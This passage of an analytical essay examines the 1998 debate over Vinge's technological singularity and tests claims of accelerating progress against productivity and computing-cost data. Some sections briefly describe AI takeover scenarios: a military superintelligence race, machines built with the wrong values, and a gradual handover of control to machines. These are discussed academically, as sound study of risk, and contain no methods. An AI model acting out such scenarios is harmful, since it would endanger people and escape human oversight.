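The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks. A program's designers can copy it, alter one part and run both versions side by side, which cognitive scientists cannot do with a brain. Dividing up the work also doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the one before.

More also doubted that the world would change within hours or weeks of the first superhuman mind, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". To achieve anything, such a mind would need money, experiments, and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades, but that productivity had visibly improved only in the previous few years, as companies reorganised their work around them. He thought a few superintelligences would hardly speed up the economy, while millions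 of very fast human-level minds would bring swift improvements but no sharp break.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose that a new kind of factory takes ten years to develop, and that its developers spend nine of those years thinking and one waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. Infinitely fast thinkers would still need the one year, so progress would be ten times as fast. They could finish in a month only if waiting took up less than 1 per cent of the original ten years. More's argument is therefore strong against a transformation in days, but it does not rule out a tenfold acceleration, which people living through it might well call sudden. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a later essay from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that artificial intelligence able to replace human researchers would produce about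 this much acceleration, with a century of technological progress in a decade.

More made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots when superintelligence arrived. Vinge relied on something similar in his replies to others. When Benford argued that superhumans would still depend on everybody else for power and supplies, Vinge replied that they would soon have their own infrastructure. He told Anders Sandberg that new technologies would be so superior, and so easy to install, that owners would have to abandon even huge investments in the old ones. Neither reply explains how the machines would get their first factories, and at that stage they would most need the money and the slower partners that More described.

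### Vinge's case for a fast transition

Vinge still based his expectation of rapid change on the evolutionary analogy from his 1993 paper, in which computers simulate the results of actions much faster than people can imagine them. To Hanson, this seemed to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking get faster, and he raised two difficulties. First, progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, processors had since become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

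Hanson also identified speed as the point of disagreement. Most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might create superhuman minds, and a world hard to imagine, over the next billion years. Vinge thought the same changes would likely take a few years. A person could therefore accept everything Vinge said about the power of such minds and still reject the singularity.

Finney (1998) offered the best defence on the list. He did not think Vinge meant that progress was proportional to processor speed. Computer simulations can also be larger and more detailed than anything a person can imagine, so they might contribute little until they passed some threshold and a great deal afterwards. In 1998 the world's computers might still have added too little to human brainpower to affect economic growth. Hanson's historical figures might therefore not show the effect, but for the same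 reason they cannot support it. The threshold was possible, but there was no evidence for or against it.

In the same message, Finney suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories would produce new ideas faster than society could absorb them. Some people would rush ahead while others held back, and a "social shear" would open between them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. He added that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years. No economy had ever grown so fast for long, but he doubted this rate was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

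Yudkowsky expected a rapid transition, though he conceded that his series of halving intervals, in which computers design faster computers, was an illustration and not a plausible scenario. Given computing power equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He based this on his knowledge of programming and his confidence in his own ability, which nobody else on the list could check.

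On 15 September, Vinge said it would be foolish to bet, then ranked the possibilities. His first was a "very hard takeoff", an abrupt transition that he thought would come from computing spread over many small devices. His second was that there would be no singularity, because programmers had failed to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into a kind of global organism.

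Vinge hoped the transition would be slow, which he called "ever so much safer". In his grimmest example, two states race to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that whoever finishes first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this might cause human extinction. A transition lasting years would give the two governments time to negotiate and inspect each other's laboratories, which they could not do in a few hours.

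The next day Hanson gave up trying to focus the debate on a single claim. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but it now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In his view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but was not willing to defend them. Other people were defending singularities of their own, and one told Hanson that the proper subject was "Earth's Singularity", not Vinge's. Hanson's criticism of Vinge on timing is fair, because Vinge gave only the one analogy, and nobody on the list showed how to get from it to an estimate in days or months.

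### How the singularity might fail

Vinge took seriously the possibility that no singularity would come, and imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why this had been obvious all along. He thought the likeliest explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", an early version of the rule from his 2005 talk that software gains lag far behind hardware gains. He admitted that the counterpoint was a "bungle" as it stood, because he had no measure of how effective software is.

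In this future, the Y2K problem, caused by programs that stored the year as two digits, is only the first famous example of a wider problem. Every later attempt to build a very large system also fails, because small faults multiply faster than programmers can fix them. But such disasters would be weak evidence against a singularity, since Vinge expected some even on the way to one.

Vinge proposed watching how programmers worked to judge whether a singularity was coming. If they kept engineering systems with every step fixed in advance, he would bet on failure. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms of animals. He thought people would accept such systems even where lives were at stake, since they had long trusted dogs.

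This was one of the few tests in the debate that anyone could later apply. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, began to take over image recognition in about 2012, within Vinge's fifteen years. That counts against his picture of failure, but it doesn't show how sudden a later transition would be.

### Goldfish and people

Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. The 1998 commentators more often attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, which he had illustrated by saying that nobody could explain the modern world to a goldfish.

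Hanson argued that this comparison assumes a single ladder of intelligence, on which no creature can understand anything much higher up. Theories of language, logic and computation instead draw a sharp line between narrow systems and general ones, which can express and eventually work out a huge range of things. Humans crossed that line when they acquired language. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, so it is a poor guide to what a person could understand about a better mind. A group can also understand things that no single member does. Hanson wrote that the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

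Vinge summarised Hanson as saying that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, "though perhaps slowly". Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition still went the other way. The slowness may matter more than either of them allowed. If a machine makes a plan and carries it out in an hour, and people need a year to follow the reasoning, they can understand the plan only long after it has been carried out.

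Finney reached a similar conclusion to Hanson's without assuming that the lower creature understands anything. An insect's behaviour has a simple model of the world built into it, and that model often works on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape human collectors, while lice and cockroaches have thrived in human company. People might likewise predict the few things about superhumans that matter most to people, without understanding superhuman thoughts. This offers only limited reassurance, since the butterfly's model also fails when a collector's net is too fast for it to escape.

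### What people could still predict

Bostrom objected to the claim of unpredictability partly because of its practical consequences. The claim is that people cannot know anything about the world after superintelligence. If they believed that, they would have no reason to steer events, because they could not tell which present actions would lead to a better result. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" was already stopping clever people from thinking about the subject, and that Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans instead. In July, one member of the list had already told Hanson that he did not see how anyone "who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about such a future.

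Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such minds competed, he expected economic reasoning to explain part of their behaviour. More ambitiously, he argued that people could forecast the outcome from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. It would share those values unless its builders made a serious mistake, and it would be powerful enough to rearrange the world to fit those values. The future would then follow one of a fairly small number of paths, each ending in the state that best satisfied a particular set of values.

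The condition about mistakes is very important, because if builders often failed to give a machine the values they intended, knowing the builders' values would not help a forecaster much. Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, but someone could build one by mistake. He also accepted that people who knew which values would prevail might still be unable to work out which world would best satisfy those values, or to imagine living in it. In that sense, he wrote, superhumans might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But people can still predict many features of a life they cannot imagine.

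Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, began by asking what "predictable" means. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain of the result, but the evidence made a Clinton victory very probable. Nielsen thought people could make useful predictions of this kind about a world run by machines, and could at least rule some things out, because any mind has to obey physics and mathematics.

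Relativity is one source of such limits. A signal faster than light could carry messages into the past, which gives physicists a strong reason to think it impossible. In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so physicists can find new limits on future machines in physics they already know.

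Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding a logic circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. A description of 300 bits can specify a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary program can solve the problem efficiently in every case. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, although no one had proved it at the time.

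These limits hold for a mind of any intelligence. Vinge had once suggested that superhumans might attain any goal that a human could state and objectively measure, but he accepted that the limits supplied clear exceptions. Still, they exclude very little that people worry about. A machine that cannot exceed the speed of light might still protect humanity or destroy it. Nielsen conceded that his examples were "arguably not so interesting", and he was not sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) later argued that the complexity of the world also restricts what any mind can predict, and therefore how much intelligence can achieve.

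Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would take charge of everything people care about. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans have not displaced bacteria, which live mostly in places people do not want. If machines preferred some other niche, human affairs might remain as predictable as before. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that the machines might choose the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with everyone else.

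### How far Vinge retreated

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge said that "a more level-headed view of superhumanity" had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. In this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, just as human awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in the brain. Vast unconscious processing would supply something like extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature fairly easily.

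Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, thought that companies were already such creatures. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions draw on more prior work than any single mind could do. If he was right, people have lived alongside superhuman intelligence for generations and can predict much of what it does, such as an airline's preference for aircraft that burn less fuel. But companies consist of people who can explain their own part of the work, and Vinge's machines might have no such members.

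Vinge had also described a superhuman world in a short 1996 essay attached to his replies. In it, billions of linked minds merge and divide to suit the task. They compete as bacteria do, by exchanging useful information, so the losers continue to take part. He introduced the essay as one possible "flavor of unknowability", but if he could describe possible versions of that world, it was not wholly unknowable.

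Vinge defended the word "singularity" on other grounds. Michael Lorrey, a member of the list, preferred to think of a horizon that recedes as people approach it, because those who become more intelligent can also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience it this way, but he doubted that they would still be the same person afterward. A human embryo grows continuously into a child, yet it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved on to better things.

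Hanson accepted the softer wording, finding it "hard to object much" to the claim that superhuman progress would be qualitatively less understandable. The participants nearly agreed on this question, though not on the question of speed. Vinge kept his intuition, however. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more committed than most people to an event horizon beyond which nobody could see, and added that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing.

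### Joy, Hillis and gradual change

The argument reached a much larger public in April 2000, when Wired published an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him tell the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had considered this science fiction, partly because he expected Moore's law to meet physical limits around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics then persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years, and that computers in 2030 might be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec envisioned.

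Hillis, whose knowledge of computing and physics Joy respected more than anyone else's, told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This was much calmer than his 1994 talk, in which he compared people to amoebas that could not work out what they were creating. The two remarks are compatible, since a series of small steps can lead to a world that nobody could have imagined at the start.

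Gradual change can still be dangerous, though. Joy had also shown Hillis a passage that Kurzweil's book quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called the crimes murderous but thought he had to confront the argument. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized from them. Eventually society becomes so complex that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Each step is small, and people get used to it. Hillis's answer describes the pace of this danger but gives no reason to think people would avoid it.

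Joy mainly feared things that could copy themselves, whether robots, engineered organisms or microscopic machines, and these would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous. A bomb explodes only once, but a device that copied itself every hour would have more than a trillion descendants after forty hours if it did not run out of material. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but a small group might need only knowledge to use the new technologies. Joy also thought the breakthrough to self-replication could come as suddenly as the cloning of the first mammal, so he disagreed with Hillis about speed as well as safety.

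Joy considered defensive shields but rejected them as too slow to develop and probably as dangerous as the threat. That left "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. As precedents, he cited the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. These precedents show that states can renounce a technology, a possibility Vinge's argument from competition had left out. But those weapons had little commercial value, whereas companies were developing the three technologies he feared for profit. Joy admitted that inspectors would need access to businesses on an unprecedented scale.

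### Society and software

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and his co-author Paul Duguid replied that Joy, like the optimists he feared, mistakenly treated technology as though it developed by itself, when laws, markets, institutions and public opinion shape it at every stage. They recalled that in the 1950s, when engineers had barely planned the first industrial reactors, futurists were already predicting a nuclear power plant in every home. Enthusiasts expected power monopolies and cities to disappear, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. In a version of the reply in the book *The Invisible Future*, they noted that early warnings about nuclear technology came from Einstein and Oppenheimer, neither of whom was an enemy of science.

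Joy's essay contains evidence for and against this view. He reported that the public was uneasy about genetically modified food and seemed to oppose its sale without labels. But he also wrote that more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn already contained genes from other forms of life, so public resistance had not yet stopped much. Brown and Duguid's argument works best against predictions that everyone will adopt a technology, because adoption needs the consent of millions. It is much weaker against Joy's worst case, in which one fanatic releases a plague without needing anyone's consent.

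Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer, attacked both the optimists and the pessimists in his 2000 essay "One Half a Manifesto". He observed that programs did not improve along with hardware and often became slower and more bloated as computers got faster. He concluded that a race of superintelligent robots was more likely to crash than to take over. Lanier was predicting the failure that Vinge had described as one scenario. His complaint was reasonable for handwritten programs, but he did not show that trained networks would have the same fault, and their abilities later rose steeply with the computing power available to train them.

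Lanier agreed that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes, but he held that particular people would be responsible for them. He thought people who described machines as an independent force were giving up that responsibility, and that their prediction could come true because they had stopped trying to influence the result. This objection, unlike his other one, doesn't depend on the quality of software.

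## Was technological progress in fact speeding up?

Between 1980 and 2000 computers improved faster and faster, while output per hour in most rich countries grew more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Writers could therefore find either acceleration or a slowdown in this period, depending on what they measured. According to Eden, different authors have measured intelligence, computing per dollar, economic output, the flow of energy through matter, and the spacing of milestones in history.

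Kurzweil made the boldest claim, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. In his talk for Edge, he said that the whole twentieth century had therefore brought only as much change as 25 years at the then-current rate, though smooth doubling gives about 14 years. Doubling every decade for a century would make progress about a thousand times as fast at the end as at the start. Acceleration on that scale should be easy to find in almost any statistics.

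### Charts of milestones

For evidence outside computing, Kurzweil relied mainly on a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the intervals shrink steadily.

A chart like this can show acceleration where there was none. Suppose people made one important invention every ten years for a thousand years. A historian with room for seven of them, whose readers care most about recent times, picks those from 640, 320, 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 320, 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10 years, which would form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The gaps also shrink towards the year in which the historian is writing, so someone who used the same method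 in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500.

Historians can list too many recent inventions even if they try to be fair, because older inventions leave fewer traces and writers tend to lump them together. For example, "agriculture" is one entry, while the telephone, radio and television are three. Hillis's sequence of shrinking intervals has the same weakness.

Kurzweil answered that he had not chosen the events to suit his theory, because lists compiled by other people show the same pattern. In 2005 he plotted fifteen of these lists, including ones based on the Encyclopaedia Britannica and on the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar". He drew on Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected thirteen sets of milestones for a 2002 paper. The agreement between the lists is good evidence that Kurzweil did not invent the pattern, but it doesn't remove a bias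 that all the compilers share, since they were all people looking back from the same few decades.

Sagan's biological milestones illustrate the problem because they are all branches of the family tree that leads to people: the first complex cells, vertebrates, amphibians, mammals, primates, hominids and *Homo sapiens*. On modern dating, vertebrates appeared roughly 520 million years ago, amphibians 370 million, mammals 220 million and primates 60 million, so they are all about 150 million years apart. The rapid succession at the end comes from the last two entries, hominids and *Homo sapiens*. A list that traced a beetle's ancestry would have its own cluster of recent branches.

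Some of the acceleration is certainly real. Archaeologists can date stone tools, and hand axes changed very little for more than a million years, so nobody thinks lost records explain the difference between Stone Age and Victorian rates of invention. The milestones support an acceleration from the Stone Age to the industrial age, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether progress sped up between 1950 and 2000, because the result for that period depends most on which events are chosen.

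Modis himself reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. The physicist Eric Chaisson tried to avoid lists of milestones by measuring the energy that flows through each gram of a galaxy, a living thing or an aeroplane. According to Eden, Chaisson accepted that evolution was accelerating and that superintelligence might be its next step, but saw no reason to think that this step would be more important than earlier ones.

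### Watching the trend that is about to peak

Capabilities that engineers can measure are better evidence than milestones. Heylighen, who believes in acceleration, gives examples from travel and communication. Magellan's ships took more than two years to sail round the world in the sixteenth century. Jules Verne's traveller took 80 days in the nineteenth, a plane in 1945 took two weeks, and a supersonic plane takes less than a day. A 10,000-byte letter carried on horseback for a month conveys 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph sent about 3 bits per second, the first data links of the 1960s sent 300, and the best optical fibres sent billions.

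The early figure is misleadingly low because it is based on a single letter, and a courier's bag could hold a thousand. A bag that full would have carried 30 bits per second, ten times the telegraph's rate, although each letter still took a month to arrive. The later figures do show a striking acceleration. Between the telegraph and the 1960s, the rate rose a hundredfold in about 120 years, doubling about every eighteen years. From then until Heylighen wrote in 2007, the doubling time was less than two years.

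Transport speeds rose in the same way and then stopped rising. Concorde, the last supersonic airliner, made its final flight in 2003, and the airliners of 2026 are no faster than those of 1970. Anyone who extended the curve in 1969, the year of Concorde's first flight and the first Moon landing, would have forecast poorly despite having excellent data.

Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, thought forecasters regularly moved to a new measure of growth when the old one slowed. They first watched world population, which for a time followed a hyperbolic curve. When its growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. At each point, he wrote, people pay most attention to the parameters "that are just about to peak", because these are the hottest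 trends, and all earlier history then looks like preparation for that one explosion. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

Chislenko's remark explains how people could honestly see acceleration in every decade without any one quantity accelerating throughout. Kurzweil could reply that technology works this way, with a new S-curve taking over as each old one flattens. That reply holds when both curves measure the same thing, such as calculations per dollar. But faster computers don't continue the trend of faster aeroplanes, because they don't shorten passengers' journeys.

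Kurzweil said in the Edge talk that life expectancy had grown by a few days each year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks each year in the nineteenth and more than a hundred days each year by his own time. But in 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen at an almost constant rate since 1840, by about three months a year. Over that period, more and more countries caught up with the record.

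### The cost of computing

The best evidence for the acceleration theory comes from computing. The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to the nineteenth century, when clerks did sums by hand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he estimates that computing improved by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014.

The figure fits his chart only as a rise in the amount of computing that a dollar buys, not as the fall in cost he describes. A cost that fell by 53 per cent every year for 74 years would shrink by a factor of about 10^24, but the whole chart covers only sixteen powers of ten. An amount that rose by 53 per cent a year would double about every twenty months and grow by a factor of nearly 10^14 over the same period.

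In an earlier study, from 2007, Nordhaus had found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with slow progress before it and very fast progress afterwards. This looks more like a single jump to a new growth rate than the smooth upward bend Kurzweil drew through the same century. Progress accelerated somewhat further within the fast period, up to the late 1990s, at least by Moravec's figures.

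That did not last either. Nordhaus noted in 2017 that chip speeds might have been improving more slowly over the previous decade, though he thought parallel machines and better software had made up for it in many uses. By his figures, the speed of the fastest supercomputers grew 82 per cent a year between 2007 and 2016, when the record stood at 93 thousand trillion operations per second. At that rate the record would have passed a million trillion in about 2020, though Nordhaus expected this by 2017. It passed that mark in 2022, so the doubling time had lengthened from about fourteen months to about twenty.

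Nordhaus mainly argues that cheap computing need not make the whole economy grow faster, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". People still need food, energy, buildings and one another's labour, and most spending goes on things whose cost has not fallen by a factor of trillions, as computing's has.

### Output per hour

If technology as a whole had been accelerating, people's incomes should have shown it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* makes this inference from Kurzweil's theory, and observes that in *The Singularity Is Near* he was reluctant to turn his ideas into forecasts of economic growth. The most direct statistic is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated its yearly growth as follows:

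| | 1950–1973 | 1973–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Western Europe | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Japan | 7.7% | 3.0% |

Some of the slowdown in Europe and Japan was inevitable, because their earlier growth had come partly from rebuilding after the war and adopting methods that American firms already used. The United States had nobody to catch up with, but its growth in output per hour also fell by almost half, from 2.8 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent. At the lower rate, output per hour takes 47 years to double instead of 25.

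Growth in output per hour slowed after 1973 even in absolute terms, the weak standard by which any exponential growth counts as accelerating. If output per hour was 100 in 1973, it would have risen by 2.8 the next year at the old rate but rose by only 1.5 at the new one. After 22 years at the new rate, it stood at about 139, and the yearly gain was still only 2.1. Each year of the early 1990s therefore added less than the last year of the boom.

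Total factor productivity is closer to what economists mean by technical progress. It is the part of economic growth that remains after they subtract the effect of longer hours and more capital. In Nordhaus's chart for the United States, which uses estimates by the economist Robert Gordon for the earlier years, productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and "slowed to a crawl" after 1970.

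Gordon explained this shape in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In his view, electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed almost every part of daily life between 1870 and 1970, but each could do so only once, as when motor vehicles replaced horses in cities. Computers changed entertainment, communication and office work, which are a much smaller part of what people do and buy. Gordon thought most of their economic benefit arrived between about 1994 and 2004, when American productivity growth recovered to nearly 3 per cent a year before falling back.

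His account fits the dates well, but like the milestone lists, it relies on a judgement made after the event about which inventions matter. Slow adoption, which More had pointed to in 1998, is another possible explanation. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s but got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned the buildings around them. The productivity figures of the 1980s might likewise have been too early to show what computers would do. Such a delay would be consistent with computers being an important technology, but it would not support the claim that the effects were already accelerating when Vinge and Kurzweil wrote.

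Others blamed the statistics. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that official figures missed much of the value of new digital products. Nordhaus agreed that the figures understate real output in some sectors, such as mobile phones. He then looked at industries outside information technology, reasoning that if computers were improving in ways the statistics missed, the firms that used them should show unexplained gains. He found no broad gains of this kind in the years up to 2014.

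Growth has picked up since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that American output per hour has risen by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. It rose by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the third quarter's annual rate of 4.9 per cent was the strongest since 2020. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so the United States has returned to about its usual pace. In manufacturing, output per hour has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.

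Small revisions to the data can change the apparent trend in productivity. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put productivity growth over the year at 2.1 per cent. In March it raised its estimate for the period since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson relied on a related revision, which cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The same output from fewer workers means higher productivity, and he calculated growth of about 2.7 per cent for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that he took this as a sign that businesses were starting to see returns on their investments in artificial intelligence.

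### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus also asked what the statistics would look like if a singularity were approaching. He defined a singularity in economic terms, as the point at which growth passes 20 per cent a year, fast enough to double output in less than four years.

In his model, firms produce things with labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software that keep getting better. Whether growth speeds up depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, firms can do little with more computing unless they also have more workers, so better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, firms shift towards computing as it gets cheaper. The fastest-improving part of the economy then makes up a growing share of the whole, and overall growth speeds up.

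Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, information capital that improves by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about seventy years. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. Economic growth can therefore accelerate while technical progress stays steady, so even a real surge in growth would not prove that invention was speeding up.

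Consumers could produce a milder version of the effect by spending a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption from 1929 to 2012, Nordhaus instead found a slight tendency for people to spend a smaller share on things whose prices fell quickly, which lowered growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

He proposed six production-side signs of an approaching singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's set of indicators, *Tracking the economic singularity* (last updated 1 July 2026), keeps three of them and adds others.

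| Sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and machines replace labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped because the ratio might fall instead |
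| Information makes up more of all capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics hide large productivity gains | No | Dropped as too hard to measure |

In a study published in final form in 2021, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when about 80 per cent of income goes to capital, and he projected that the United States would reach that share around 2100. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers outside farming received 52.7 per cent of the income from what they produced, the lowest share since records began in 1947, leaving 47.3 per cent for everything else. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, that remainder would still not reach 80 per cent until about 2096.

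The Stanford researchers, led by Brynjolfsson, rate twelve indicators. Two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The neutral ones include output growth and both measures of productivity, which show no break from recent levels, so Brynjolfsson is more cautious in the tracker than in his article. The researchers compare recent values with those they would expect if each trend had gone flat in 2010, so a share that has kept rising for decades scores highly. They describe both strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as long-running rises of this kind. Both changes are large, but neither sped up suddenly when modern artificial intelligence arrived.

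*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the tests, includes the objection that Nordhaus used fairly little data from a short period and a model with strong assumptions about how technology works. That is a fair objection to projections as far ahead as 2100. Productivity might also be among the last things to change, as in the simulation, where growth looks ordinary for decades. The tests are much better at showing whether the economy had accelerated by a given date than at ruling out a later acceleration, and they show that it had not accelerated by mid-2026.

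### Counting inventions

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Navy's research centre in China Lake, California, used milestones to argue that innovation was in decline. In 2005 he took more than 7,000 events from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873. By his own time it had fallen to about seven events a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. American patents per head had peaked in 1915. Huebner fitted an S-curve to the data and estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit.

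Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. Seven events per billion people comes to about four a year for the half-billion people alive in 1600, and about 45 a year for the 6.5 billion alive in 2005, so on his own figures the total was more than ten times as high. The total is more useful for judging how fast the world is changing, and the rate per person for judging whether invention is getting harder. A falling rate per person is consistent with the history of chips, where manufacturers needed many more researchers to keep up a steady pace.

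Kurzweil replied that the list of events was arbitrary and so could not measure innovation. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to his own charts. Smart, of Singularity Watch, argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where historians do not notice it. A new phone contains thousands of improvements, but a reference book lists the phone at most once. Editors also need time to recognise what was important, so the most recent decades have fewer entries. Smart's explanation is plausible, but it implies that counting listed events cannot detect the acceleration, so anyone who accepts it needs other evidence. Drexler suggested tracking particular capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport and the cost of computing.

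### Two million years of output

Over a long enough period, world economic growth has plainly accelerated. In a 2000 paper, Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few eras, each with a steady exponential growth rate. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, roughly every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry.

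On this account, growth sped up abruptly twice, first by a factor of more than 200 and then by about 60, and hardly at all in between. If a third jump of similar size occurred, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly suggests" that such an era might begin within a century. This generalises from only two jumps, but the theory contrasts usefully with Kurzweil's. It predicts a long period of steady growth followed by a sudden change, so steady growth in the 1980s would be no evidence against a coming break, and growth data from that decade could not have revealed one.

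Other researchers have described the same history as a single curve that steepens throughout, close to a hyperbola. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a model of this type in which, taken literally, world output becomes infinite around the middle of the twenty-first century. One contributor to the forum discussion replied that periods of slow acceleration tend to persist, and that roughly forty years of relative stagnation should delay such a date by at least twenty to forty years. Another reason for doubt was that population growth may have driven the acceleration but was no longer doing so.

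The data are too uncertain to show which description is right. Published estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put the world's population at 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC, 170 to 400 million in AD 1 and 425 to 540 million in 1500. The low figure for AD 1 and the high one for 1500 imply that population doubled about every 900 years between those dates, faster than before. The high figure for AD 1 and the low one for 1500 imply a doubling time of more than 17,000 years, so growth had nearly stopped. Estimates of income are even less reliable. The economist Bradford DeLong, whose series Hanson used, had to infer early incomes from population growth because no records exist. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that most figures from before the modern period are close to guesswork, and that the reliable ones fit a single jump at the Industrial Revolution about as well as a smooth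 hyperbola.

The figures from 1950 onwards are much more reliable, and they show a slowdown. By Maddison's estimates, world output grew by 4.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by 3.0 per cent between 1973 and 1998, so the doubling time rose from about 14 years to 23.

### What sped up between 1980 and 2000

Only a few things, including computing per dollar and the capacity of data links, were accelerating in the strict sense that their doubling times were shrinking. American productivity growth also rose, but only in the last five years of the century and only to a rate the country had seen before. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, and record life expectancy kept rising by three months a year. World output was growing much more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, and airliners had stopped getting faster. World population growth fell from about 2 per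 cent a year in the late 1960s to 1.3 per cent in 2000.

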